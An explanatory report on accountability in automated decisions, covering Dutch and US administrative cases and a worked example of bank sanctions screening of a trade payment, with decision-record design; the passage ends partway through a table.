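# Accountable and unaccountable mediation in automated decisions: decision records, appeals and pauses

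## What makes an automated decision accountable

Automated decision systems are computer programs that institutions use to make decisions about people and firms, or to prepare decisions for an official to sign. They settle tax returns, benefit claims and traffic fines, and determine which bank payments go through at once and which wait for a check. An automated decision is accountable when the person or firm it affects can find out how it was made, dispute it before someone with the power to change it, and rely on the institution to stop the system if it keeps going wrong. Scholars of law and public administration studied this problem long before today's AI, because it arises even when a simple program applies a rule and nobody looks at the individual case.

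### From a camera to a fine

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) compares how the Netherlands handled ordinary speeding offences before and after automation. Until 1990, a police officer stopped the car, spoke to the driver and chose between a warning and a ticket. A driver who did not pay went before a public prosecutor, who could lower the fine or drop the case, and then before a judge. Each of these officials had considered the circumstances and could have explained why the driver had to pay.

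Under the system that followed, a roadside camera photographs the number plate and registers the offence. Police administrative staff enter the data, and the file goes over a network to a central collection agency, whose computers generate and send the fine. If the driver does not pay, the computers also generate the reminders.

Suppose the driver wants an explanation. The police can say where they put the camera, and the clerk can say what went into the computer. Staff at the collection agency verify addresses and handle payments the computer could not process, but they make no legal judgement that they could defend. In the early years, the penalty notice did not carry the agency's telephone number. The people who wrote the software could explain how it converts 15 kilometres an hour over the limit into a sum of money, but they have never seen this driver's case, and the driver has no obvious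 way to reach them. No official looks at the case until the driver appeals to the public prosecutor, whose powers have shrunk. A prosecutor could once reduce a fine when a traffic sign had been missing, but by 2002 the law no longer allowed it.

The camera, the network and the software perform *mediation*, which is the filtering, scoring, drafting or deciding done by a system that stands between an institution and those its decisions affect. Researchers have not settled on this term. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, applies it to software that stands between officials and their own files, while Bovens and Zouridis describe much the same systems as a type of bureaucracy. The broad sense is useful because it covers systems that only draft or recommend, which can shape an outcome as much as systems that decide. The *affected party* is whoever bears the consequences, here the driver.

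### Accountability as a relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify some conduct to the forum. The forum can question both the conduct and the adequacy of the explanation, then pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An observer can check whether these conditions are met, which is harder with the broader everyday political use of "accountable", often little more than praise for decent conduct.

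The word "may" matters in Bovens's definition because the possibility of consequences, even if the forum never imposes them, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. Bovens chose "consequences" over "sanctions" because an ombudsman in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtains redress, and because a forum may also approve or reward. Bovens also counted a forum's power to block or amend a decision as a consequence, and this is usually what an affected party wants most. Transparency alone does not meet the definition, because an agency that publishes its rules has given a forum useful material but has not yet had to answer to one.

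The definition is hard to meet for automated decisions. Software cannot owe anyone a justification, so a person or an organisation must, and an organisation can provide one only if somebody inside it knows how the result came about. In the speeding fine case, the prosecutor hears appeals and so serves as the forum, but now receives a weaker explanation and can do less with it.

### Where the discretion went

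Bovens and Zouridis attributed this weakening to a shift in discretion. They started from the "street-level bureaucrat", Lipsky's 1980 term for public employees who deal with citizens directly and have real latitude in what they grant or impose. Officials in the Dutch student grants office once had wide latitude. A head of department who saw an applicant arrive by car concluded that the applicant could pay for an education, and officials awarded a female student less because she could sew her own clothes. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new statute in 1986, the computer decided without them, and an application reached a person only if the student objected.

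The discretion passed to the designers, lawyers and programmers who turned the statute into decision trees. When they decided what a vague word meant, their decision applied to every student. One of their choices was how the grants software treated travel expenses, which an administrative court later refused to accept. Automation also had benefits. A program can't be influenced by what an official might see in the car park, and research cited by Bovens and Zouridis found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems fully supported them.

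*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes two Dutch systems whose decision rules had become almost untraceable. One decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year, and the other decided 77% of child benefit applications in 2014. The software had grown by additions over many years, and even the IT experts could not isolate the rules from the administrative process around them. Agencies had also begun to rely on one another's data. The tax office's figure for a person's income went into a national database, and other bodies used it in their own decisions. When an agency withdrew a decision recorded as a code in such a system, staff sometimes could not delete the code and could only attach a note that it was wrong.

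Researchers disagree about how far discretion has moved. A 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, reported by Zouridis and colleagues, found that operational staff kept their room for interpretation and that automation only hid it. Formally, nothing has changed, since a minister or senior manager must still approve every new application or link between agencies. Either way, the person legally responsible for a decision may know little about the choice that produced it, which is a problem for the person affected.

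### Technological due process

Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) examines how automation undermines the procedural safeguards that American law places on public agencies. When an agency decides an individual's case, due process requires notice and an opportunity to be heard. When it makes a general rule, the public can normally comment first. A programmer who codes an eligibility rule in effect makes policy for everyone, and the system then applies that policy to each claimant, but neither set of safeguards takes effect.

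One of Citron's cases was Colorado's public benefits system, where programmers entered more than 900 incorrect rules between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that had no basis in federal or state law. The state took about two years to correct it. Other errors gave food stamps to students who did not qualify. The system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations, and it kept no record of the facts and rules behind them. These errors occurred even though eligibility workers reviewed and finalised the system's output throughout. Citron attributed this partly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it, and concluded that having a person sign off on decisions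 makes less difference than it appears to.

Citron therefore recommends that systems generate an audit trail showing the facts and the actual rule applied at every small step. She says hearing officers should be trained about automation bias and should explain in detail why they relied on a computer's finding. She also wants agencies to run test cases written by independent policy experts before launch and after each policy change, and vendors to publish the source code unless public safety weighs against it.

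The obvious objection is cost, which Citron answers partly with arithmetic. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision, courts weigh the cost of an extra procedure against its value in preventing error. Suppose an expert charges *F* to decipher a benefits program, and correcting a wrong decision is worth *b* to the average claimant. A court that looks at one claimant compares *F* with *b* and refuses the expert. But if the expert finds a faulty rule that affects *n* people, the correction is worth *n* × *b*, which can exceed *F* when there are thousands of claimants. The calculation is incomplete, because nobody knows whether there is a fault until the expert looks. Citron's examples don't show how often such systems err, since audits, lawsuits and newspapers had already exposed these failures, but they do establish that a serious error can persist under human review.

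### Accountability sinks

Institutions sometimes do not mind that nobody can answer for a decision. In *The Unaccountability Machine*, Dan Davies coined the term *accountability sink* for a structure that absorbs the consequences of a decision so that no individual has to answer for them. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, an online reading note on the book, reproduces the condition for such a structure to work, which is that what happens to the affected person must have no influence on how the system runs. In the note's example, a hotel company cuts its cleaning staff to improve its accounts. A guest arrives to find no room ready, the clerk can offer a voucher, and the executive who made the cut never hears about it.

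The essay *Accountability Sinks*, from the blog 250bpm, describes a case closer to automated decisions. A credit company's cards had space for 24 characters, and some applicants had longer names. When employees pointed this out, the business team decided to reject those few applicants instead of redesigning the card. The applicants got no reason and had nobody to complain to. Davies calls it a fundamental law that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. By that standard, neither the hotel clerk nor a customer service agent at the credit company is accountable, even if the customer, and sometimes the employer, blames them.

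The same essay also defends such arrangements. Its author, a former reliability engineer for Gmail, points out that tenure lets academics pursue risky research without justifying each failure, and that start-up investors do not hold founders liable for an honest failure. Google's engineers write "blameless" reports after an outage, on the theory that people who fear punishment hide what they know. In 1991 an air traffic controller at Los Angeles, Robin Lee Wascher, cleared a jet to land on an occupied runway, and 35 people died. She told her supervisor what she believed had happened and later testified at the official hearings. Nobody punished her, and the inquiry could turn to the poor equipment and distracting duties that all the controllers worked with.

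This is a good argument against punishing people for mistakes, but it is a weaker defence of the credit company. Wascher gave a full explanation to a body that could question her and recommend changes, so the link that Davies describes remained intact even though she was not punished. Start-up investors know the risk and price it in beforehand, whereas the applicant with a long name agreed to no risk, and the company learned nothing from the rejection. An institution can therefore protect its staff generously and still be accountable, provided that complaints reach someone who can change the system.

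### The layer that routes and drafts

Niu is concerned with a break inside the institution, between the official who signs and the software that prepares what the official signs. The model comes from Chinese imperial government. Only Ming emperors could approve a decision, but they could not work through all the documents that arrived, so secretaries attached to each one a slip with a proposed reply. Approving a reply took a stroke of the brush, while refusing it meant thinking the matter through again, so in practice the drafts became the decisions. Under the Tang, palace eunuchs who had begun as messengers came to control which reports reached the emperor first.

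Niu finds both powers in current software. A retrieval program selects the few documents that a language model or an official will read, and a drafting program writes fluent text. Checking that text properly means repeating the work the institution bought the software to avoid, so officials tend to approve it. In this "Chancellor Trap", officials keep the formal right to decide, but the capacity to shape decisions moves to the software that routes documents and drafts text. Niu also expects this software to absorb errors internally, so that fewer become public.

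To test that last point, Niu assembled data on ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024, with 80 country-years in the main model. The model tested whether a country's score on the United Nations' Online Service Index, a measure of digital government services, predicted whether the AI Incident Database would contain any incident for that country the following year. The database is a public collection of reported AI failures and controversies. The model compares each country with itself over time, which removes lasting national differences. The coefficient was −1.004, with a standard error of 0.498. As the index runs from 0 to 1, a rise of 0.1 went with a fall of about ten percentage points in the probability of a recorded incident. The result is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. A second model's result was significant at 5%, but it covered only six countries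 because its method drops any country whose outcome never changed. The index showed no clear relation to the number of incidents per inhabitant.

The association is weak evidence for the theory. Niu concedes that states with good digital services may simply be safer, and that the data cannot distinguish a safe administration from one whose failures go unreported. The measures are also only loosely related to the proposed mechanism, because the database covers AI failures in private business as well as in government, and a country can offer excellent online services without using software to draft officials' decisions. Niu's historical cases are stronger evidence. In both the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, Robodebt, harm accumulated for a long time in a highly digitised state before it became a political issue. Two scandals cannot show how common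 the pattern is, but they do show that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a system works.

### Why the safeguards need each other

Three safeguards address these failures. A *decision record* stores the inputs to one decision, the rule and system version used, the outcome, who had authority and how to challenge it. It makes the decision open to later examination, a quality legal scholars call reviewability. An appeal takes the decision to a *named reviewer*, an identified person with the information, time and authority to change it. A *pause trigger* is a condition, fixed in advance, that stops a system or part of it until someone authorises a restart. *Accountable mediation* has all three in working order.

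Without a decision record, the reviewer of an appeal has only the outcome and the complaint to examine, and automation bias favours the outcome. Records without appeals provide only transparency, which Bovens found insufficient. If the system cannot be paused, appeals correct one case at a time while the faulty rule keeps producing others. Appeals are also a main source of warning that a pause is needed. Internal monitoring can detect a crash or a sudden jump in refusals, but it may miss a wrong rule that runs exactly as coded, which the cancer patients in Colorado were better placed to notice.

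The EU's AI Act will require some of this for high-risk systems, including logging and human oversight. These duties were postponed and now begin on 2 December 2027.

International trade payments are a hard case for decision records, appeals and pauses. When a bank's software finds a possible match between a payment and a sanctions restriction, the bank suspends the payment or its accompanying document while it checks. The automated decision in such a *sanctions hold* is itself a pause. Switching off the software could let money reach a sanctioned party, but leaving it on when it is faulty can delay money an innocent exporter has already earned.

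## How a sanctions filter stops a trade payment

A letter of credit is a bank's written promise to pay a seller who hands over specified documents. Exporters use it so they don't have to trust a distant buyer to pay, and importers use it so they don't have to pay before the goods ship.

In an invented example, a company in Vietnam sells $400,000 worth of coffee to a company in Egypt. The buyer asks its bank in Cairo, the *issuing bank*, to issue the letter. The seller knows little about that bank, so a bank in Singapore adds its own promise to pay. This *confirming bank* has to pay the seller even if the issuing bank never reimburses it. The seller loads the coffee onto a ship called the MARIN STAR and receives a bill of lading from the carrier. This document is a receipt for the cargo, and the buyer will need it to collect the coffee in Egypt. The seller presents it to the confirming bank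 with the invoice and any other papers the letter requires, such as an insurance certificate. If the documents match the terms of the letter, the confirming bank pays the seller and sends them to the issuing bank. The issuing bank reimburses the confirming bank, collects the money from the buyer and gives the buyer the bill of lading.

Most letters of credit incorporate UCP 600, a set of rules that the International Chamber of Commerce brought into force in 2007. Under these rules a bank has at most five banking days after the day of presentation to decide whether the documents comply. It examines only the documents, not the coffee, which the seller has already shipped. A bank that refuses must list its objections in a single notice within the same five days, and if it misses the deadline it can no longer argue that the documents were defective. UCP 600 does not mention sanctions. A possible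 sanctions match is not a defect in the documents, and the rules give a bank no extra time to investigate one.

### What the banks check

Banks check a trade against sanctions when they issue or confirm the letter of credit, when the documents arrive and when they send the money. A ship's name may first appear in the documents, since the parties often choose the ship after the bank has issued the letter. Friling Law's *OFAC Blocked My Wire Transfer* (2026), a guide for companies with frozen payments, notes that an international payment often passes through several banks and that each runs its own check. Payments in dollars usually go through a bank in New York, which brings US law into a sale between Vietnam and Egypt.

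| What the bank checks | Where it finds the details | What it compares them with |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, seller, carrier, insurer and other banks | Letter of credit, invoice, payment message | Names on sanctions lists |
| Owners of those companies | Customer files, company registers | Names on sanctions lists and size of the holding |
| Ship | Bill of lading, ship registers | Names and identification numbers of listed ships |
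| Ports | Bill of lading | Countries and regions under embargo |
| Goods | Invoice, bill of lading | Lists of restricted goods |

Goods are harder to check than names, because an invoice may describe a restricted machine part in vague or false terms. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the UK, has assessed the sanctions controls of more than 150 firms since February 2022. Its *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that controls on trade were less mature than controls on listed people and companies. Firms said they often had only part of the information about a transaction. Some searched the free-text fields of payment messages for high-risk goods, and others used ship-tracking data to check the documents.

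### Matching a name

A filter that matched only identical names would miss abbreviations, typing errors and alternative transliterations. Banks therefore use *fuzzy matching*, in which software scores how similar two names are and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold. One widely used method is edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other.

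Suppose a sanctions list includes a ship called the MARINA STAR. Adding one letter to MARIN STAR produces that name, so the edit distance is 1. The longer name has 11 characters, including the space, and dividing the distance by this length gives

similarity = 1 − 1/11 = 0.91.

The bank has set its threshold at 0.85, so the software raises an alert and the payment stops. An analyst then compares the ships' identification numbers. These seven-digit numbers are issued under an International Maritime Organization (IMO) scheme and stay with a ship through changes of name, owner and flag. The two numbers differ, so the alert is a *false match*, meaning it concerns a party, ship or good that is not subject to sanctions.

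Whether a given threshold stops a payment depends on the formula used to compare the names. A related measure counts only insertions and deletions, divides the count by the combined length of both names, and subtracts the result from 1. For the same two ships it gives 1 − 1/21, or 0.952. With a threshold of 0.95, the bank would have let the coffee payment through under the original formula, which gives 0.909, but stopped it under this one.

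### Why most alerts are false

Most alerts are false even when the filter is fairly accurate, because few of the names it checks belong to anyone under sanctions. Suppose a bank screens 100,000 names, of which 20 are true matches. Its filter catches 95% of the true matches and wrongly flags 2% of the other names. The bank then gets 19 true alerts and about 2,000 false ones.

- True alerts: 20 × 0.95 = 19
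- False alerts: 99,980 × 0.02 ≈ 2,000

Fewer than one alert in 100 correctly identifies a sanctioned party, and the filter still misses one of the 20 sanctioned parties. True and false alerts would be equally common only if the filter wrongly flagged about one innocent name in 5,000. The bank could raise its threshold to reduce false alerts, but the filter would then miss more sanctioned parties.

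The FCA's figures suggest that true matches are rare. Among firms that reported screening, 98% had found no true match in their payments since 2022, and 95% had found none among their customers. These figures cannot show that the filters work, because a firm whose filter missed every sanctioned party would also report no matches.

### From alert to decision

Larger banks usually review alerts at two or three levels. A first-level analyst compares the details in the alert with those on the sanctions list. If the bill of lading gives the MARIN STAR's IMO number, the analyst can clear the alert in minutes, note the reason and release the payment. If it gives only the name, the analyst may pass the case to a specialist, who looks the ship up in a register or checks its recent movements. The bank may also ask its customer for contracts, invoices, shipping documents or proof of ownership. Cases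 that remain doubtful go to a senior sanctions officer or a lawyer, who decides whether to release, reject or block the payment. Friling Law notes that the bank normally makes this decision itself, although customers often assume that the government has stopped their money.

Reviews can take up much of the five banking days that UCP 600 allows. In the FCA's data, 47% of firms resolved payment alerts within one working day on average, about a fifth took three to five days, and some could not say how long they took. Time pressure also leads to mistakes. At one wholesale bank, analysts trying to meet internal targets skipped a mandatory escalation step, and the bank processed salary payments connected with ships linked to sanctioned people.

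Once an analyst has cleared the MARIN STAR, the bank can put the ship on a "false hit list" so that the same alert doesn't stop the next payment. BCLP's *New OFSI Decision gives best guidance yet on sanctions due diligence* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a US financial institution that put a sanctioned customer on such a list because a general licence, a standing government permission for certain transactions, covered the customer. When the licence expired, nobody updated the list, and the institution kept dealing with the customer without permission. The US authorities accept false hit lists but advise firms to review them regularly and whenever a customer's ownership or business changes. The MARIN STAR would need a fresh check if its owner sold it.

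### Blocking and rejecting

US sanctions rules, administered by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), require banks to block some payments and reject others. A bank must *block* a payment when a sanctioned person whose property is subject to blocking has an interest in it. The bank freezes the money in an interest-bearing account until the law permits its release. Ownership generally does not change, but the owner cannot use the money. A bank must *reject* a payment when the transaction is unlawful but no such person has an interest in the money. It then refuses to process the payment, and the money generally goes back to the sender.

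FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, illustrates rejection with a former sanctions programme on Sudan. Two companies, neither on a sanctions list, wanted to make a payment for an export to Sudan. The programme prohibited the trade, so a US bank could not process the payment, but the bank had no reason to keep the money.

An interest can be indirect. National Law Review's *Blocking, Rejecting and Reporting* quotes the 50 percent rule, under which a company counts as blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it, even if the company itself is on no list. OFAC's *If my financial institution receives a wire going to an embassy* adds that the rule covers a transfer that only passes through a US bank. If two blocked persons each owned 25% of the Egyptian coffee buyer, the New York bank would have to freeze the buyer's payment, even though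 neither the buyer nor the seller has an account there.

Under the US *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (eCFR, 1997), a bank must report a blocked or rejected transaction to OFAC within ten business days. The report must describe the transaction and everyone who took part in it, name any sanctioned target, and give the date, the value in dollars and the legal authority for the bank's action. The bank must identify the particular sanctions programme, not just call someone a "Specially Designated National", the general label for people on OFAC's main list. It must also supply a contact person and copies of the relevant documents, such as the letter of credit, invoice and bill of lading. For a rejected transaction, the bank need only report what it knew at the time.

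A bank that holds blocked property also files an annual report by 30 September on what it held on 30 June. It may pool blocked funds in one account, but OFAC requires a clear audit trail so that the bank can later identify and release a particular sum. OFAC estimated in 2024 that it would receive about 137,000 submissions of all kinds a year under these regulations. The sanctions on Russia had greatly increased the number.

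### Releasing money blocked by mistake

Suppose the New York bank overlooks the ships' numbers and blocks the coffee payment because it mistakes the MARIN STAR for the MARINA STAR. OFAC gives a bank two ways to correct such an error. One is to release the money on its own authority and file a report within ten business days explaining the mistaken identity. But the bank may face a civil penalty if a blocked person did have an interest in the money.

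The safer course for the bank is to ask OFAC for a "Compliance Release". It emails OFAC its contact details, a description of the property and its value, the date it was blocked and the bank's reasons for thinking the block was a mistake. OFAC may ask for more material, then decides whether the bank should release the money. The regulation sets no deadline for that decision. The procedure covers only cases in which no blocked person ever had an interest in the property. If a sanctioned shareholder has since sold their shares in a company, for example, the original block was correct and the bank needs a licence to release the money.

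The seller cannot use this procedure. OFAC's rule (Federal Register, 2024), which took effect on 8 August 2024, extended it from mistaken identity to typographical and similar errors, but only the party that blocked the property can use it. The owner of the money must persuade the bank to act or apply to OFAC for a specific licence, which permits one otherwise prohibited transaction. A licence is an awkward remedy because the seller has done nothing that needs permission. A petition for removal from the sanctions list would not help, because the seller is not on it.

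The affected party can therefore take the matter to OFAC, but the procedure designed for this kind of mistake depends on the cooperation of the bank that made the mistake. That bank has an incentive to refuse, because it risks a penalty if it releases money wrongly. The same incentive is also relevant to *Kuvera v JPMorgan*, a Singapore case about a letter of credit.

### Language models as name matchers

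Better matching would leave fewer mistakes to correct. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025), two researchers on the staff of the US Federal Reserve Board, tested whether large language models could provide it. They paired each of 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists with four alternatives, making 2,756 pairs. The alternatives were an identical copy, a random name or address, a different way of writing the same one, and a similar-looking one that belonged to somebody else. OpenAI's GPT-4o helped to write the last two. For example, "Havin Bank Ltd" counted as a match for "Havin Bank Limited", but "Haven Banking Co." did not.

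Four large and four smaller models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral AI and Amazon scored each pair from 0 to 100. Allen and Hatfield compared them with several fuzzy matching methods, including edit distance and Jaro-Winkler, which counts matching characters and gives extra weight to the start of a name. *Token sort* puts the words of each name in alphabetical order before comparing them, and *token set* separates the words that two names share from the rest. The strongest fuzzy method was a "weighted ratio", which adjusts the scores from several measures and takes the highest. To help it, the researchers also standardised abbreviations beforehand, changing "ltd" to "limited".

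| Method | False positives | True matches found | Time for 400 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy matching | Baseline (weighted ratio) | Baseline (weighted ratio) | About 0.007 seconds (average of fuzzy methods) |
| Smaller language models | 80% fewer | About 11% more | 135 seconds |
| Large language models | 92% fewer | About 11% more | 180 seconds |

The error figures are averages for thresholds between 80 and 95. Fuzzy matching found far fewer true matches as the threshold rose, but the language models' results hardly changed because they scored most pairs close to 0 or 100.

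The language models' main drawback was speed. A large model took almost half a second per pair, and a bank has to compare each payment with many listed names. Allen and Hatfield therefore tested a cascade. Software first accepts identical names as matches, then dismisses pairs with a weighted ratio below 45 and accepts those above 98. Only the pairs in between go to a language model. This cut the average time for the large models from 180 to 99 seconds with almost no loss of accuracy, and a cascade using the fastest large model took 49 seconds. The paper gives no prices and leaves out the staff time that fewer false alerts would save, which could be worth more than the computing costs.

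In the example of 100,000 names, a 92% cut would reduce 2,000 false alerts to 160. The bank would have far fewer alerts to review and would stop far fewer payments to innocent sellers, but about nine in ten of the remaining alerts would still be false. The estimate is also optimistic, because half of the pairs in the study were true matches, while a bank's payments contain hardly any.

The test left out much of what makes screening difficult. It covered no personal names or ships, and all its organisations and addresses came from ten countries whose main languages use the Roman alphabet. Allen and Hatfield note that the most common original languages on OFAC's lists include Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The test also counted some one-letter changes as proof of a different organisation. A model that follows this rule would clear the MARIN STAR, but it might also clear a sanctioned person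 whose name has an alternative spelling. Only further information, such as an IMO number, can settle such cases, and the models were given just the two strings. Their instructions also required a number with no explanation, which would give an analyst little to review.

Developers have since released stronger models. *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), from the data provider OpenSanctions, describes the provider's experiments with language models that identify duplicate entries for sanctioned people and politicians. OpenSanctions expects screening to move towards "narrative matching", in which software uses facts about a person's life as well as the name. This is a different task from the one in the Federal Reserve study, so we cannot use it to judge whether the 92% figure would hold for real payments. The FCA also found firms with large trade finance businesses exploring AI to find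 anomalies in trade documents.

### When the filter misses a match

A filter can also let a sanctioned party through. The FCA tested firms' filters with names from the UK Sanctions List. With exact names, 90% of the alerts identified the right party, but this fell to 75% when the testers changed the names slightly. Results improved during the testing programme. Both percentages are shares of the alerts raised, so they do not show what share of sanctioned names passed without an alert.

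Some of the causes were simple. Some filters ignored one-word names or names containing digits, and others failed when a name was too long for the system. One wholesale bank's filter recognised ships' names only in a particular format or with a particular prefix, so the bank processed payments that mentioned ships linked to a sanctioned person. In several cases, a firm could not explain why a name had produced no alert without asking its software supplier.

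The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), which enforces financial sanctions in the UK, penalised Bank of Scotland in a case that involved both a missed spelling and human error. According to OFSI's official report, *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), a British citizen under UK sanctions opened an account at Halifax, a division of the bank, on 6 February 2023. The customer's passport had no middle name and spelled the other names slightly differently from the sanctions list, with letter changes common in transliteration from Russian. The sanctions filter raised no alert.

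The next day, a separate check for politically exposed persons, such as senior officials and politicians, did raise an alert. That check used a commercial list that the bank's parent company had bought, which contained the passport spelling. Staff did not begin their review until 20 February. The reviewer discovered that the customer had been under sanctions but concluded that both the UK and the EU had lifted them, when only the EU had. The bank's instructions did not explicitly tell staff to refer every possible sanctions connection to specialists. Another £75,000 reached the account before the bank identified the customer on 24 February, during an investigation of a related account.

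The bank processed 24 payments worth £77,383. OFSI set the penalty at £320,000 and halved it because the bank had reported itself promptly. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) advises firms to test their filters on spelling variants and to tell front-line staff exactly when and how to escalate a concern. The bank also had the right information two weeks before it acted, but it left the account open pending review of the alert. The FCA found that some other firms also left accounts unrestricted while they investigated a possible match.

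On 2 September 2026, OFSI issued a larger fine, of £4.73 million, to Citibank's London branch over 970 payments worth about £19.7 million. According to Mondaq's *Six Lessons From The Citibank Sanctions Fine*, the failings included backlogs of alerts, delays in restricting accounts and a failure to match "PAO Sovcomflot" ("PAO" indicates the type of company) with "Sovcomflot", a Russian shipping company.

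A filter using the edit-distance formula could miss such an obvious match. The prefix and the space after it add four characters to a ten-letter name, so the similarity is 1 − 4/14 = 0.71. With a threshold of 0.85, the filter would stop the innocent MARIN STAR and let Sovcomflot through. Token set matching would give the Sovcomflot pair a perfect score, because one name contains every word of the other. Whatever formula Citibank used, lowering the threshold far enough to catch pairs like this would cause many more false alerts, so a bank does better to choose a method suited to the variation it expects.

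### Screening customers instead of payments

The EU no longer lets banks check each instant euro payment against the EU's own lists of people and companies under asset freezes. These payments must arrive within ten seconds, at any time of day. No analyst can clear a false match that quickly, so a bank that screened every payment would have to reject the innocent ones its filter flagged.

Under the EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024, banks that offer instant transfers screen their own customers instead. Since January 2025, they have had to do so at least once every calendar day, and immediately after any new or amended EU asset freeze takes effect. They may not screen the payer or the payee against the EU asset-freeze lists again during an instant transfer. The sender's bank has already checked the sender, and the recipient's bank has checked the recipient. In the UK, by contrast, the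 FCA found that nearly six in ten of the firms that screened payments did so in real time.

The EU's approach spares innocent customers many false matches, but each bank must rely on the other's screening. If a bank fails to recognise one of its own customers, as Bank of Scotland did, no second check against the EU lists during the transfer can catch the mistake. The approach also depends on up-to-date lists, and only about two-thirds of the UK firms in the FCA's proactive work said they loaded changes within a day.

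The regulation leaves other checks in place, including those for trade restrictions and other countries' sanctions. It would not have helped the coffee seller, whose payment was in dollars and was stopped because of a ship's name. Daily customer screening does not cover the ship, the MARIN STAR, because a ship is not a bank's customer.

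## What a decision record must contain

To explain to the coffee seller why its payment stopped, the bank must have stored the right information at the time. People call this an audit trail, but the term covers at least three different things, and a bank can have two of them and still be unable to explain the hold.

### Logs, evidence and decisions

A *system log* is a list of events that software writes as it runs. It might show that the filter received the payment message at 10:42, raised an alert and moved the payment to a queue. Engineers use logs mainly to find faults. The *material before the decider* is the evidence available when the decision was made, here the payment message, the bill of lading and the sanctions list. A decision record covers the step from that evidence to the outcome. It contains the rule, who or what applied it, and what the result means.

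*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a consumer credit business that checked applicants' identities with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by calling other software. The business had plenty of logs of these calls, but the entries did not include the applicant's case number. An auditor who started from a refused application therefore could not reliably find the documents and policy checks behind the refusal. To fix this, the business had to alter and retest every tool the agents used.

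Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, compared a decision record with a conventional log of permitted and refused requests. Chernov's prototype chooses among services that could carry out a task, and stores the rules it applied, the alternatives it rejected and the reasons. This record contained the answers to all six of Chernov's audit questions, while the log contained the answers to two. Chernov designed both the record and the questions, so the result does not show how much a real auditor would gain.

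The reasons should also be recorded when the decision is made. US courts judge a public agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a 2020 Supreme Court decision that allows an agency to elaborate later on its original reasons but not to add new ones. That rule does not bind a bank, but the same worry applies, because someone who writes an explanation after a complaint knows which explanation would be convenient. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) argues that a trail assembled from software logs afterwards is evidence of what a system did but not of its reasoning, so Seck's design writes an entry at each step as the system runs.

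### Reviewability, stage by stage

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) offers a framework for choosing what to store. It draws on English administrative law, in which courts usually ask whether a public body followed a proper process rather than whether it reached the right result. For example, a decision-maker must consider all relevant information and ignore anything irrelevant. A court can often check this from the factors a model's designers chose and the data the model received, without understanding how the model works internally. The framework therefore covers the whole life of a system, in four stages.

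The first is commissioning, when managers decide what the system is for, assess its risks and buy its parts. They should record the reasons for the project and keep any impact assessment and the contracts. A contract should also let the buyer get information from the supplier. Some firms in the FCA's review needed such information to explain a missing alert.

During model building, developers collect and clean data, then train and test the model. Cobbe and colleagues want developers to record the options they rejected and how they defined success. They cite an American model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, it rated black defendants as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white defendants. Its developers called it fair because black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. No model could have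 met both standards in that situation, so a reviewer needs to know which standard the developers chose. A simple name filter has no training data, but the bank still chose a threshold of 0.85, and it should keep the test results behind that choice.

The record of the decision-making stage includes the inputs and outputs of each decision, the software version, what staff saw on their screens and what happened next. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually occurs, because daily practice often differs from the manual. At the wholesale bank where analysts skipped a mandatory escalation step, a reviewer relying on the written procedure would have thought the step took place.

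The last stage, investigation, covers audits and disclosures. The organisation records why it carried out an audit, what it found and what it changed. It also records who received information and when.

At every stage, the information should be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to the people who will review it. This method covers what to keep, but Cobbe and colleagues leave the format of the records to later work. A bank could follow the method and still have to collect the explanation of one hold from several departments.

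### Four uses and ten questions

Brandes proposes a test for whether the record of a single decision is sufficient. The record must be true, and a reader who has only the record and the items it cites must be able to *explain* why the decision was made, *bound* it by working out how far anyone may rely on it, *re-derive* it from the same material, and *challenge* it.

These uses require a record to answer ten questions. Brandes justifies each question with a removal test, which checks whether a reader loses at least one use when that question is left blank and the other nine are answered. The table applies the questions to an invented record of the hold on the coffee payment, written before an analyst has looked at the alert.

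| Question | Uses that need it | Entry for the MARIN STAR |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What was asserted, and by whom? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The filter flagged the MARIN STAR as a possible match for the listed ship MARINA STAR |
| 2. Why was the matter unsettled? | Explain, bound | The names differ by one letter, and nobody has compared the IMO numbers |
| 3. What material was used? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Ship's name on the bill of lading; OFAC list as of 2 November 2026 |
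| 4. Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | Filter version 4.2, under a procedure approved by the head of sanctions compliance |
| 5. Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Hold a payment if a ship's name scores 0.85 or more; edit-distance score 0.91 |
| 6. What resulted, where and for how long? | All four | Hold on this $400,000 payment from 10:42 on 3 November until 17:00 on 4 November, when a senior officer must release, renew or block it |
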